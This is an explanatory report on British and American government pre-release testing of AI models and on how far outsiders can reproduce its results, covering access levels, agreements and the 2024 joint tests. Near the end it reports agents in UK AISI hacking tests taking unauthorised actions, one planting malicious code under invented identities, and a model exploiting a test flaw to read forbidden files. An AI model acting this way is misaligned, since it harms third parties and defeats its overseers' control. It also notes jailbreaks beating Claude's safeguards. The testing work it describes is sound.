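# Government pre-release testing of AI models and whether it can replace open replication

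## What do the institutes do, and what is open replication?

In government pre-release testing, a state body examines a new AI model before its developer releases it to the public. Britain and the United States have done this since 2024, each through a small institute that relies on developers' consent. The institutes test mainly for abilities that could threaten national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers run similar tests and report the results in a system card, a document describing a model's abilities, risks and safety tests. Outside researchers often cannot repeat those results, and many want the access they would need to try.

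### The two institutes

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute (UK AISI) in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Until then, almost no one except the companies that built the most capable models could test them. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. Its mission, according to its website, is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It has over 100 technical staff, including former senior employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute and narrowed its brief to matters such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime, leaving out bias and freedom of speech.

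The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) also dates from November 2023. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency for measurement and technical standards. A few days before the institute was founded, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required developers of certain models to share test results with the federal government and directed NIST to write guidelines for evaluating harmful capabilities (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, 2024).

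President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2025) described it as industry's primary point of contact within the government for testing and collaborative research. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would continue to assess the capabilities and risks of AI systems.

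CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It did so by 12 October 2026, when UK AISI used the new name on its website. The change follows the federal government's switch from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", a term that some experts call more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026), in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. CAISSI's tasks, listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. They also include guarding American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments, so the body that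 tests American companies' models is also responsible for defending those companies' interests abroad.

CAISSI is small for this much work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent leader, and two former officials told the reporter that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. The article also says the centre no longer publishes its research. That is too strong if it means all research, because two weeks later NIST invited public comment on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring uplift, or how much an AI system adds to what people could do without it. In August, Congress had asked only why the centre's reports on how safely certain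 AI systems perform had stopped appearing.

Most of the centre's testing was never public. MeriTalk reports that the centre made its first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had completed over 40 evaluations, some of them on models that remained unreleased, by the time it added three more companies in 2026.

### What a test result belongs to

A test score describes one version of a model in one setting. Developers often revise a model without changing its name, so testers need to specify a snapshot, a version whose weights (the learned numbers that determine its outputs) are fixed. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It came in three dated versions, from May, August and November 2024, and the default version could change with each release.

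The test setting is the scaffold, the software around the model during a test. It supplies tools and prompts and limits the number of attempts. In a hacking test, the scaffold might provide a command line and ten tries at each task. With one try instead of ten, the same model would probably score lower. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also notes that scaffolding can change performance significantly when the underlying model stays the same.

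Testers also differ in how much of the model they can see. Casper and colleagues took the usual terms from software security:

- Black-box access lets a tester send inputs and read outputs.
- Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words, or its activations (the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer).
- White-box access opens all the internals and lets the tester fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data. Fine-tuning can bring out harmful abilities that lie dormant in ordinary use.

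The boundaries are a bit arbitrary. Charnock and colleagues classify fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, and call access white-box only when testers can also change the training objective. Their black-box level goes well beyond what a paying customer gets. It can include a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests, the model's raw reasoning, and the ability to turn off input and output filters.

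Researchers disagree about how much access a good test needs. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off). *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum, and argues that its results reflect how the system behaves in practice and that it carries less risk than deeper access. I expect this disagreement to matter less for repeating a published test than for auditing.

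In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) reviewed 66 safety papers and interviewed 12 researchers. They found that most evaluation work needs little more than the ability to query a model many times. If the original testers worked only from the model's outputs, a second team with access to the same version can too.

### Reproduction, replication and fresh evaluation

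A reproduction repeats a test with the same model snapshot, tasks, scaffold and scoring to check whether the result is the same. In a replication, a new team tests the same claim with its own materials to check whether the claim holds. A fresh evaluation covers a new question, or an old question with a different model, so it cannot settle whether the earlier result was right.

A case from 2023 shows how reproduction, replication and fresh evaluation differ. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of numbers and asked whether each was prime. The March version did well and the June version badly; Michaelov and colleagues cite differences of up to 60% between versions on this test. To reproduce the March result, a second team would send the same numbers, in the same words, to the March snapshot, and would presumably get the same high score. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer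 scientists at Princeton, did something closer to a replication by using their own numbers, which were not prime. Every number on the original list had been prime. The March version answered "prime" to nearly everything and the June version to almost nothing, so the scores reflected which answer each version tended to give, not its skill at arithmetic. A reproduction would have missed this because it would have used the original list. Running that list on a model released this year would be a fresh evaluation and would not test the March result.

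Open replication is reproduction or replication by researchers who are not selected by the developer or the state and who are free to publish what they find. Papers in this field use these terms loosely. For example, Charnock and colleagues use "independent replication of evaluation runs" for what the definitions above call reproduction, since they are asking for continued access to the same model.

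### Why the public interface falls short

Anyone with an account can query most commercial models through an application programming interface (API), which lets a program send prompts and collect the answers. This access is enough for a lot of useful research but is a poor basis for checking a developer's safety results.

One reason is that the model may have been retired. Neither of the GPT-3.5 versions in the prime-number study is still available, and Michaelov and colleagues point out that research on retired models "expires" along with them. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024) observe in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* that developers also replace versions without notice. Scoring tools can change too. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) reports that toxicity rankings in HELM, a widely used benchmark, changed when researchers rescored the models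 with a newer version of the scoring interface.

Safeguards are another problem. A public product wraps the model in hidden instructions and filters, which Charnock and colleagues say can obscure the limits of what the model can do. Suppose a system card reports that a model without safeguards solved 40% of a set of dangerous chemistry problems. An outsider who tries similar problems on the public product and gets only refusals can't tell from them whether that figure is right. The outsider may not even know whether a refusal came from an input filter, the model itself, or the user interface, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) note in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*.

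Testers also need many attempts because model outputs vary from run to run. If the true success rate is 50%, 100 independent attempts give a 95% margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and 1,000 attempts reduce it to about 3. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 attempts, a tester needs about 3,000 attempts. Charnock and colleagues warn that usage limits can prevent testers from getting statistically significant results. Cost can also prevent this, and a doctoral student told Bucknall and Trager that these experiments get "pretty expensive" without free credits from the developer.

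Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, avoid most of this because a downloaded copy stays fixed and comes without the provider's filters. Ten of the 18 academic papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample studied only open models, and five relied on an API. But a result from an open model cannot confirm what a developer says about a closed one.

### What researchers ask for

Four demands recur in this literature: lasting access to the version that was tested; publication of the tasks, scaffold and scoring; testers whom the developer does not pick; and freedom to publish contrary results. This list is a synthesis of works with different aims. Charnock and colleagues and Casper and colleagues mostly have professional evaluators and auditors in mind, who may work under confidentiality. Longpre and colleagues want protection for a much wider group, and write about models already on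 the market. Open replication therefore requires that the tested version remain available after release, but it does not require access before release.

Reuel and colleagues say that reproducing research on proprietary models depends on stable access even after newer versions arrive, and suggest that developers might restore discontinued systems on request. Bucknall and Trager recommend a "research API" that keeps old versions running. Michaelov and colleagues go further. They want researchers to be able to choose an exact version, and they want providers to commit to keeping it available for a reasonable period and give some assurance that they are honoring that commitment. They knew of no provider that offered these things.

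**Publication of tasks, scaffold and scoring.** Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can properly interpret an audit without knowing what access the auditors had and what methods they used. Michaelov and colleagues ask researchers to provide their code where possible and to report software and hardware details, which can also change results. Neither work asks for exactly the tasks, scaffold and scoring, but a reproduction needs all three. Publishing everything is risky when the tasks concern weapons. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, Canada's AI safety institute favours maximum transparency about a test's purpose and method while withholding sensitive chemical, biological and cyber material. Withholding that material would hamper reproduction more than replication, because a replicating team writes its own tasks.

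Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression that knowing OpenAI employees helps applicants get in, and that people without connections may never hear back. They propose that companies let trusted universities or nonprofits, rather than developers, decide who gets an account. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) similarly asks policymakers for an access programme under an independent mediator.

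**Freedom to publish contrary results.** According to Longpre and colleagues, the leading companies' terms of service in early 2024 prohibited independent research into most sensitive flaws, and some researchers had lost their accounts without warning while doing good-faith work. They propose a "safe harbor" in which companies would promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules, and would protect researchers' accounts from suspension. This demand partly conflicts with proposals for deeper access. Bucknall and Trager would give sensitive model information only to trusted researchers who agree not to pass it on, which they concede could limit what those researchers can publish.

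## On what terms do the institutes get models before release?

No British or American law gives either institute a right to test a model before release. Developers consent to testing on terms set out in a handful of agreements, most of them unpublished. In June 2026 a presidential order added a second American route to pre-release testing, through the intelligence and cybersecurity agencies.

### The American agreements

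On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The institute and the companies would also research how to measure models' abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. The institute planned to work closely with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies.

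NIST published this outline without the memoranda, and the outline doesn't show how many days the institute gets, how much of the model it can inspect, or whether a company can block a report. A memorandum of understanding usually records intentions that neither side can enforce in court. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, adds that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing and did not include every leading developer.

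CAISI announced its next round of agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, on 5 May 2026. It had also renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's directives and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements provide for evaluations before the public can use a model, assessment after release, and other research. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements support testing in classified environments.

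The stated purpose had also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote mostly about safety and planned to work with the British. In 2026 it wrote about national security and "the state of international AI competition", and did not mention Britain. NIST again published an announcement but not the text of the contracts.

Most of the more than 40 evaluations that CAISI had completed by then appear to have produced no public report. NIST did not list the evaluations, so the exact share is unknown, and the total may include tests of models already on the market, since the agreements cover testing before and after release. The best-known published reports on unreleased models are the two that the American and British institutes wrote together in late 2024, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI o1. NIST's list of CAISI's publications also has entries on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two models from the Chinese company Z.ai.

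The centre does not have the final say over what it publishes. In June 2026 administration officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, reportedly told it to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies put the new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays this from a Wall Street Journal story based on unnamed sources. The pause either had exceptions or did not last, because the centre's review of GLM-5.3 came out on 14 August. Z.ai released that model's weights, so the centre could test it without an agreement, and outsiders can run it to check the centre's findings.

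### Britain's arrangements

Less is public about the British terms. Leading developers have voluntarily let UK AISI test their models before release (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The British government signed general memoranda with Anthropic in February 2025 and with OpenAI in July 2025. Both deal largely with using AI in public services and the economy, and neither is legally binding.

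UK AISI had already tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 by the end of 2024, before these memoranda. It must have done so under earlier arrangements, whose terms do not seem to be public. So it is unclear how much notice the British testers could expect, or who had to approve their reports.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Much of it concerns defending government computers and critical infrastructure against attack. Section 3 deals with new AI models, and gave agencies 60 days to set up a process. The full text is in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process works like this:

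1. Several agencies develop classified benchmarks that measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, which handles electronic intelligence) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lead the work.
2. They set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting other officials.
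3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
4. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and nondisclosure apply.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

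The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. If the partners got a model a month before the public, the government could have it about two months before the public. Press reports often don't make this distinction clear. Gizmodo, for example, describes the period as up to 30 days before a model's "wider release". It also reports that an earlier draft allowed 90 days.

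Section 3 ends by saying that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models, so a developer can decline to take part, at least on paper. The Congressional Research Service points out that this could leave gaps if major developers stay out, and that the review could also miss risks if its criteria are too narrow or it is too short.

The order's benchmarks measure only cyber abilities, which makes them narrower than the institutes' work. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold. CAISI's agreements cover national security risks more broadly, and the order does not cancel them. But NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has only a consulting role in the new process. Gizmodo reported that some officials complained that the order gave a new group work CAISI was already doing.

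### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, that a White House official did not immediately explain what metrics the tests would use or how the government would report the results. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether an allied government could count as a trusted partner.

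The order makes the benchmarking process classified but does not say that the framework is. Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework under freedom of information law and then sued. *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported the suit on 3 September. The government soon handed over 132 pages with almost everything of interest blacked out, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unreleased on 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). It was also unreleased on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what nobody outside the process knew, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

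There is a decent case for keeping some of this secret. A good test of hacking ability may contain working attack methods. Developers could train a model on published tasks, which would raise its score without showing much about its general ability. A developer that knew the exact threshold could aim just below it. The companies also have trade secrets to protect. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about these models could become targets for malicious actors.

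But these reasons for secrecy apply to the tasks, the threshold and the models, not to the rules for how a company enters the process, how a trusted partner qualifies, or who may publish a result. The White House official quoted by Axios gave no specific reason, and said only that the government need not broadcast something just because it is unclassified.

In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, October 2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu objects that under the order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Liu argues that nobody outside the process with the relevant expertise can catch a mistake. Liu also criticizes the order for having no criteria for choosing trusted partners.

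The first point slightly overstates the order, under which several agencies develop the benchmarks together and the NSA director must consult others. Still, the NSA takes part in both steps, and everyone the order names works for the government. If the benchmark misstated a model's abilities, the benchmark's builders or the model's developer would be most likely to notice, and the developer may have little reason to point out an error in its own favour.

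Liu's remedy would keep the secrecy. Federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, would act as outside assessors, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. The centres already have secure facilities and government contracts, and they don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. This would add a real check, though it would take some extra time. It would not be open replication, because the government would choose the assessors and the benchmarks would remain classified.

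### How voluntary is it?

Some critics think the developers' right to refuse means little. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning think tank Center for American Progress, points to two events in June. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested it. By 8 July, the administration had reportedly approved a broad launch.

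This is good evidence that the government can influence when a model comes out, but weaker evidence about the testing framework, which did not exist until August. The export controls were a separate measure, and the think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. An analysis in Just Security argues that a compulsory permit scheme would need a statutory basis, which the order does not cite, and that the courts would quickly stop a scheme without one. That protects a company willing to sue, but one that wants the government's goodwill for its next launch may simply agree, and the events of June gave every developer a reason to do so.

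### Britain loses early access, then may regain it

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving UK AISI access. American testing bodies did get access, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. The model has relaxed safeguards and is restricted to approved partners, so the British institute could not simply sign up after the launch. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to add domestic and international partners. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the news raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review the most advanced models in future.

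On 24 September, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross leads, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before partners got the models, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Stan adds that Henry de Zoete, UK AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model.

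The request in principle changed only the order of testing, but a late American review could use up all the time before release. The British institute would then be testing a model that was already on the market.

The evidence supports one clear case of Anthropic withholding a model and one probable case, but outlets differ on the count. On 9 September both Kelly and Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called Mythos 5.1 the first model Anthropic had withheld. On 25 September Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted a second refusal within a month, after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. Kelly based that count on Politico's report of the White House request, and neither company had replied to Kelly's questions by publication. Stan used the same Politico report but named only Mythos 5.1.

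On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give Britain early access without coming into conflict with the White House, according to *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, and there seems to be no public confirmation that either company has resumed sharing unreleased models with UK AISI. The reversal only removed an obstacle to sharing, which had always been voluntary.

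### Rules that do not depend on goodwill

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that don't comply. It can also demand access to a model for its own evaluation and appoint independent experts to carry it out.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to meet the AI Act's requirements. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance another way. Signatories agree to have independent evaluators test their riskiest models, unless a model is no riskier than one they have already assessed or they look for qualified evaluators and find none. They also agree to give some independent evaluators free access after release. Signatories choose the evaluators in both cases,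 but they must publish their criteria for choosing who gets access after release.

Illinois will instead give access to auditors. A law it adopted in July 2026 will require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). No other state had required this. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety procedures without rerunning any of the tests in the company's system card.

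## What did the joint tests find, and could outsiders repeat them?

In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested two models before release: an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October, and o1, which OpenAI released on 5 December. They published a technical report on each, totalling about 80 pages. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so the scores are mostly of historical interest, but the reports still show what government testers did and how much of it someone else could repeat.

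### How the institutes tested

Neither report gives the number of days the testers had. The official summary of the Claude test, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, mentions only a "limited period" of access, and the o1 report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) is no more specific. In both cases, the institutes shared their first findings with the developer before release.

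Staff began with practice tasks, checked the results for faults in their setup, fixed them, and then ran the full set. With o1, problems remained after the full run, so staff went back to the practice tasks and ran everything again.

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent. The testing software sent it a task and a list of tools, such as a command line. The model replied with its next action, the software carried it out and returned the result, and this continued until the model finished or ran out of steps. Each institute ran its own tests:

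- **Biology:** US AISI used 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical laboratory research. UK AISI withheld its findings.
- **Hacking:** US AISI used the 40 public challenges in a benchmark called Cybench. UK AISI used 47 challenges, 15 of them public and 32 private.
- **Software and AI development:** US AISI used nine tasks from the public MLAgentBench, in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning model. UK AISI used its own set of 14 task families, just over half of them adapted from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.
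- **Safeguards:** Both institutes tested whether Claude would refuse harmful requests. They did not run this test on o1.

The testers compared the upgraded Claude with the June version and with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in some tests with o1-preview. When they tested o1, they added the upgraded Claude to the comparison.

### The scores

In the hacking scores below, a challenge counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts. On the machine-learning scale, 0% means no improvement and 100% means matching the best human result. The ± figures are one standard error and appear only where the institutes printed one for the overall score.

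| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench hacking challenges (US) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% ± 8 | 35% ± 8 |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level (UK) | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| Hacking, "apprentice" level (UK) | 36% | 29% | 46% or 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (US) | 57% ± 7 | 48% | 48% ± 4 | 49% ± 7 |
| Software engineering (UK) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
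| General reasoning (UK) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Many of these gaps amount to very few tasks. On Cybench, Claude solved 13 challenges (32.5%) and the best comparison model solved 14 (35%). On UK AISI's 14 apprentice-level challenges, Claude solved five and its June version solved four. o1's lead on Cybench is more convincing than the overlapping error ranges suggest, because every model faced the same challenges. o1 solved every challenge that any comparison model solved, plus three cryptography challenges that none of them did.

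In biology, Claude did slightly better than human experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it could use software tools. It roughly matched them at reading tables and did clearly worse on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures. o1 matched the experts on tables and seemed weaker than them on the other four sets of questions, but its cloning score reached the expert level when US AISI asked each question 20 times and took the most common answer.

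US AISI also checked whether the multiple-choice format inflated o1's scores. It rewrote 200 of the sequence questions without answer options, and scores generally fell. Strict marking caused some of the drop, since many of o1's wrong answers were off by one.

Claude's safeguards performed poorly against jailbreaks. In US AISI's test, 98% of the model's responses to harmful requests were unhelpful without a jailbreak, but under each of four jailbreaks, at least half scored four or five on a five-point helpfulness scale. UK AISI concluded that the safeguards would not reliably stop a determined attacker. Both institutes noted that earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other public models.

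US AISI and UK AISI warn readers not to treat the Claude results as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. They spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a user with more money and patience might get better results. They had also tuned their agents mainly for the two Claude versions, which could make OpenAI's models look weaker than they were. UK AISI tried only one agent design for hacking, and few of its challenges were hard enough to show the limits of a model's ability.

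### What an outsider could repeat

The table below lists what outsiders would need to reproduce the tests and shows how much of it the institutes made public. The list includes the raw transcripts, which record everything the model did during a test, because they would help explain any difference in the results.

| Needed | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Named, but described as a pre-release version | An early version with no identifier |
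| Tasks | Public benchmarks, some modified; most UK hacking challenges private | The same |
| Scaffold | Described in words, without the code | The same, with extra changes to suit o1 |
| Scoring | Mostly explained; one grader was a non-public model | Mostly explained |
| Transcripts | Not published | Not published |

Cybench comes closest to being repeatable. The challenges are public, and US AISI published each model's success rate on each one. It also gave the number of attempts (ten), the message limit (100) and the time limit per command (three minutes). But it had fixed bugs in some challenges and moved the benchmark to different testing software, and the report doesn't include the modified code. An outsider could run a very similar test but would have to guess at the details the report leaves out.

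UK AISI's hacking results are much harder to check. The institute described six example challenges and printed one sample prompt, but it did not report results for most individual challenges or state a message limit. Secrecy does keep the challenges out of training data. UK AISI found slightly lower scores on its private challenges than on the public ones, which could mean that some public answers had leaked into training data, but it had too few challenges to be sure.

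Outsiders would face a different obstacle in repeating US AISI's safeguard test, because its automated grader was a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic never released. A second team would have to use another model as the grader, and might get different scores for the same responses. The institute did publish the grader's full instructions, so outsiders can see exactly how it awarded points.

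UK AISI's biology results remain the largest gap. Both reports say the institute was not publishing them "at this time". NIST updated its summary of the Claude test in March 2025 without changing that statement.

Access to the tested model versions is also a problem. In late 2024, anyone with an account could query the version named in the Claude report, claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022, but Anthropic withdrew it from its own API in October 2025. The tested version of o1 never had a public name that outsiders could use to query it.

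Transcripts would have helped readers resolve some small inconsistencies in the reports. The summary of o1's hacking results gives a 46% success rate at the apprentice level, while the detailed section gives 36% of 13 challenges. Six out of 13 is 46%, and no whole number out of 13 gives 36%, so the summary is probably right. The o1 report also says US AISI used nine machine-learning tasks, but its results table lists eight, and the printed averages match those eight.

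More seriously, UK AISI acknowledged that it may have recorded some technical faults in the Claude test's software tasks as failures by the model. Only someone with the transcripts could count these cases. Specialists from the NSA and CISA read transcripts of US AISI's hacking tests for the o1 report, so people outside US AISI could review the results, but only within the government.

### The institutes' own second run

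US AISI retested the upgraded Claude in December as a comparison for o1. This is the closest either report comes to a reproduction, although the institute did not present it as one.

On Cybench, where the limits stayed the same, Claude solved 14 challenges, up from 13. Its average success rate on a single attempt rose from 26.5% to 29.8%. The results agree well for a test with 40 challenges.

The machine-learning scores changed much more. Claude's score fell from 57% to 49%, and its June version's fell from 46% to 30%, while GPT-4o's rose from 23% to 24%. Dropping one task does not explain Claude's fall, because it averaged 58% on the remaining eight tasks in November.

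The most likely cause is a change in the scaffold. In November an agent could take up to 60 steps, with up to ten minutes of tool use at each. In December US AISI allowed 100 steps but stopped each attempt after two hours of tool use. In the November tests, the June Claude averaged 89 minutes of tool use per attempt, the upgraded Claude 73 and GPT-4o 59, and some attempts ran well over two hours. The models that had relied most on long runs lost the most. Three models are too few to prove this, and US AISI had also switched from Anthropic's own API to Amazon's cloud service to reach Claude.

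Either way, the same institute got a result eight points lower within about a month, on a benchmark it knew well. In November, the upgraded Claude had led its June version by only 11 points. An outside team that got 49% might reasonably have thought the first result was wrong, even though both results could be correct for the scaffolds used.

### Was the tested model the one released?

Even a perfect record of a test may describe a different model from the one the public gets. Testers normally send prompts through an interface that the developer controls and don't handle the weights, so they have to rely on the developer to tell them which version they are testing. They also can't tell from the interface whether the developer trains the model further before launch.

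This problem arises in the o1 report, which calls the tested model both a version of o1 released on 5 December and an early version without all the protections planned for the public one. The tested model had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, which may have affected its scores even though the testers added ways to recover from errors. On one set of tasks involving unreliable tools, o1 succeeded in 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview in 73%. US AISI and UK AISI say they make no claims about other versions of o1, which would include the one customers received if it differed.

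The Claude report is less clear about whether the tested and released models were the same. It names the public snapshot, which suggests they were. But it also warns that an updated version might produce different results, and in one place it gives the release date as 10 October instead of 22 October. The earlier date may be an error or the date the institutes received the model. The similar Cybench scores in December are modest evidence that nothing important changed, but they cannot rule out a small change or one that affected only biology or safeguards.

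Stella Biderman, an AI researcher who works on open models, asked UK AISI this question in June 2026 after it tested Claude Mythos 5. It is unclear whether the institute replied. The question is hard to answer with a single name. Anthropic's system card, for example, describes Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as two configurations of one model. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks those safeguards and goes only to trusted partners. A hacking test of Mythos 5 can therefore show what the underlying model can do, but not how much of that ability an ordinary Fable 5 user can reach.

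Revising a model without changing its name adds to the confusion. In May 2026, about a month after the launch of Claude Mythos Preview, UK AISI reported on a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in training. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, quotes the institute's results on its two cyber ranges, simulated networks for practising attacks. The new checkpoint completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in three of ten. UK AISI made clear that it had tested a newer checkpoint, but anyone who saw only the name "Mythos Preview" could have applied the results to the wrong version.

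A developer could partly address this by giving testers a cryptographic hash of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes. At launch, it would publish the hash of the released model so that the testers could compare the two. They would still need some assurance that the published hash belonged to the model running on the company's servers. Rerunning part of the test after release would be simpler, but it would catch only large differences. The institutes said in the Claude report that they planned more extensive tests after release.

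### What later system cards include

Since 2024, the institutes' findings have often appeared in developers' system cards or in the institutes' own posts. Testing time can be very short. UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But the access could still be deep. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, in non-public configurations, along with internal security information. Ticong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the researchers' findings led the company to change its defences. An outsider testing the finished product could not have helped during development.

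UK AISI can also publish findings that embarrass a developer. In the summer of 2026 it reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 hacking test runs, and Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the actions. One agent tried to plant malicious code in a real open-source project and invented identities to persuade the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access and disabled the developer's hacking safeguards, and it said the setup did not reflect commercial use. According to Ticong, Anthropic was still reviewing the transcripts in September. The company could therefore examine the evidence more closely than outside researchers could.

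Anthropic did not give UK AISI early access to the next version, Mythos 5.1. The card for that model says an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, but the executive summary doesn't name the partner. The summary in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says external testing supported the company's own conclusion about the model's ability to do AI research, but it doesn't name the tester either. This is weak support for a reader who doesn't know who ran the test or what they found.

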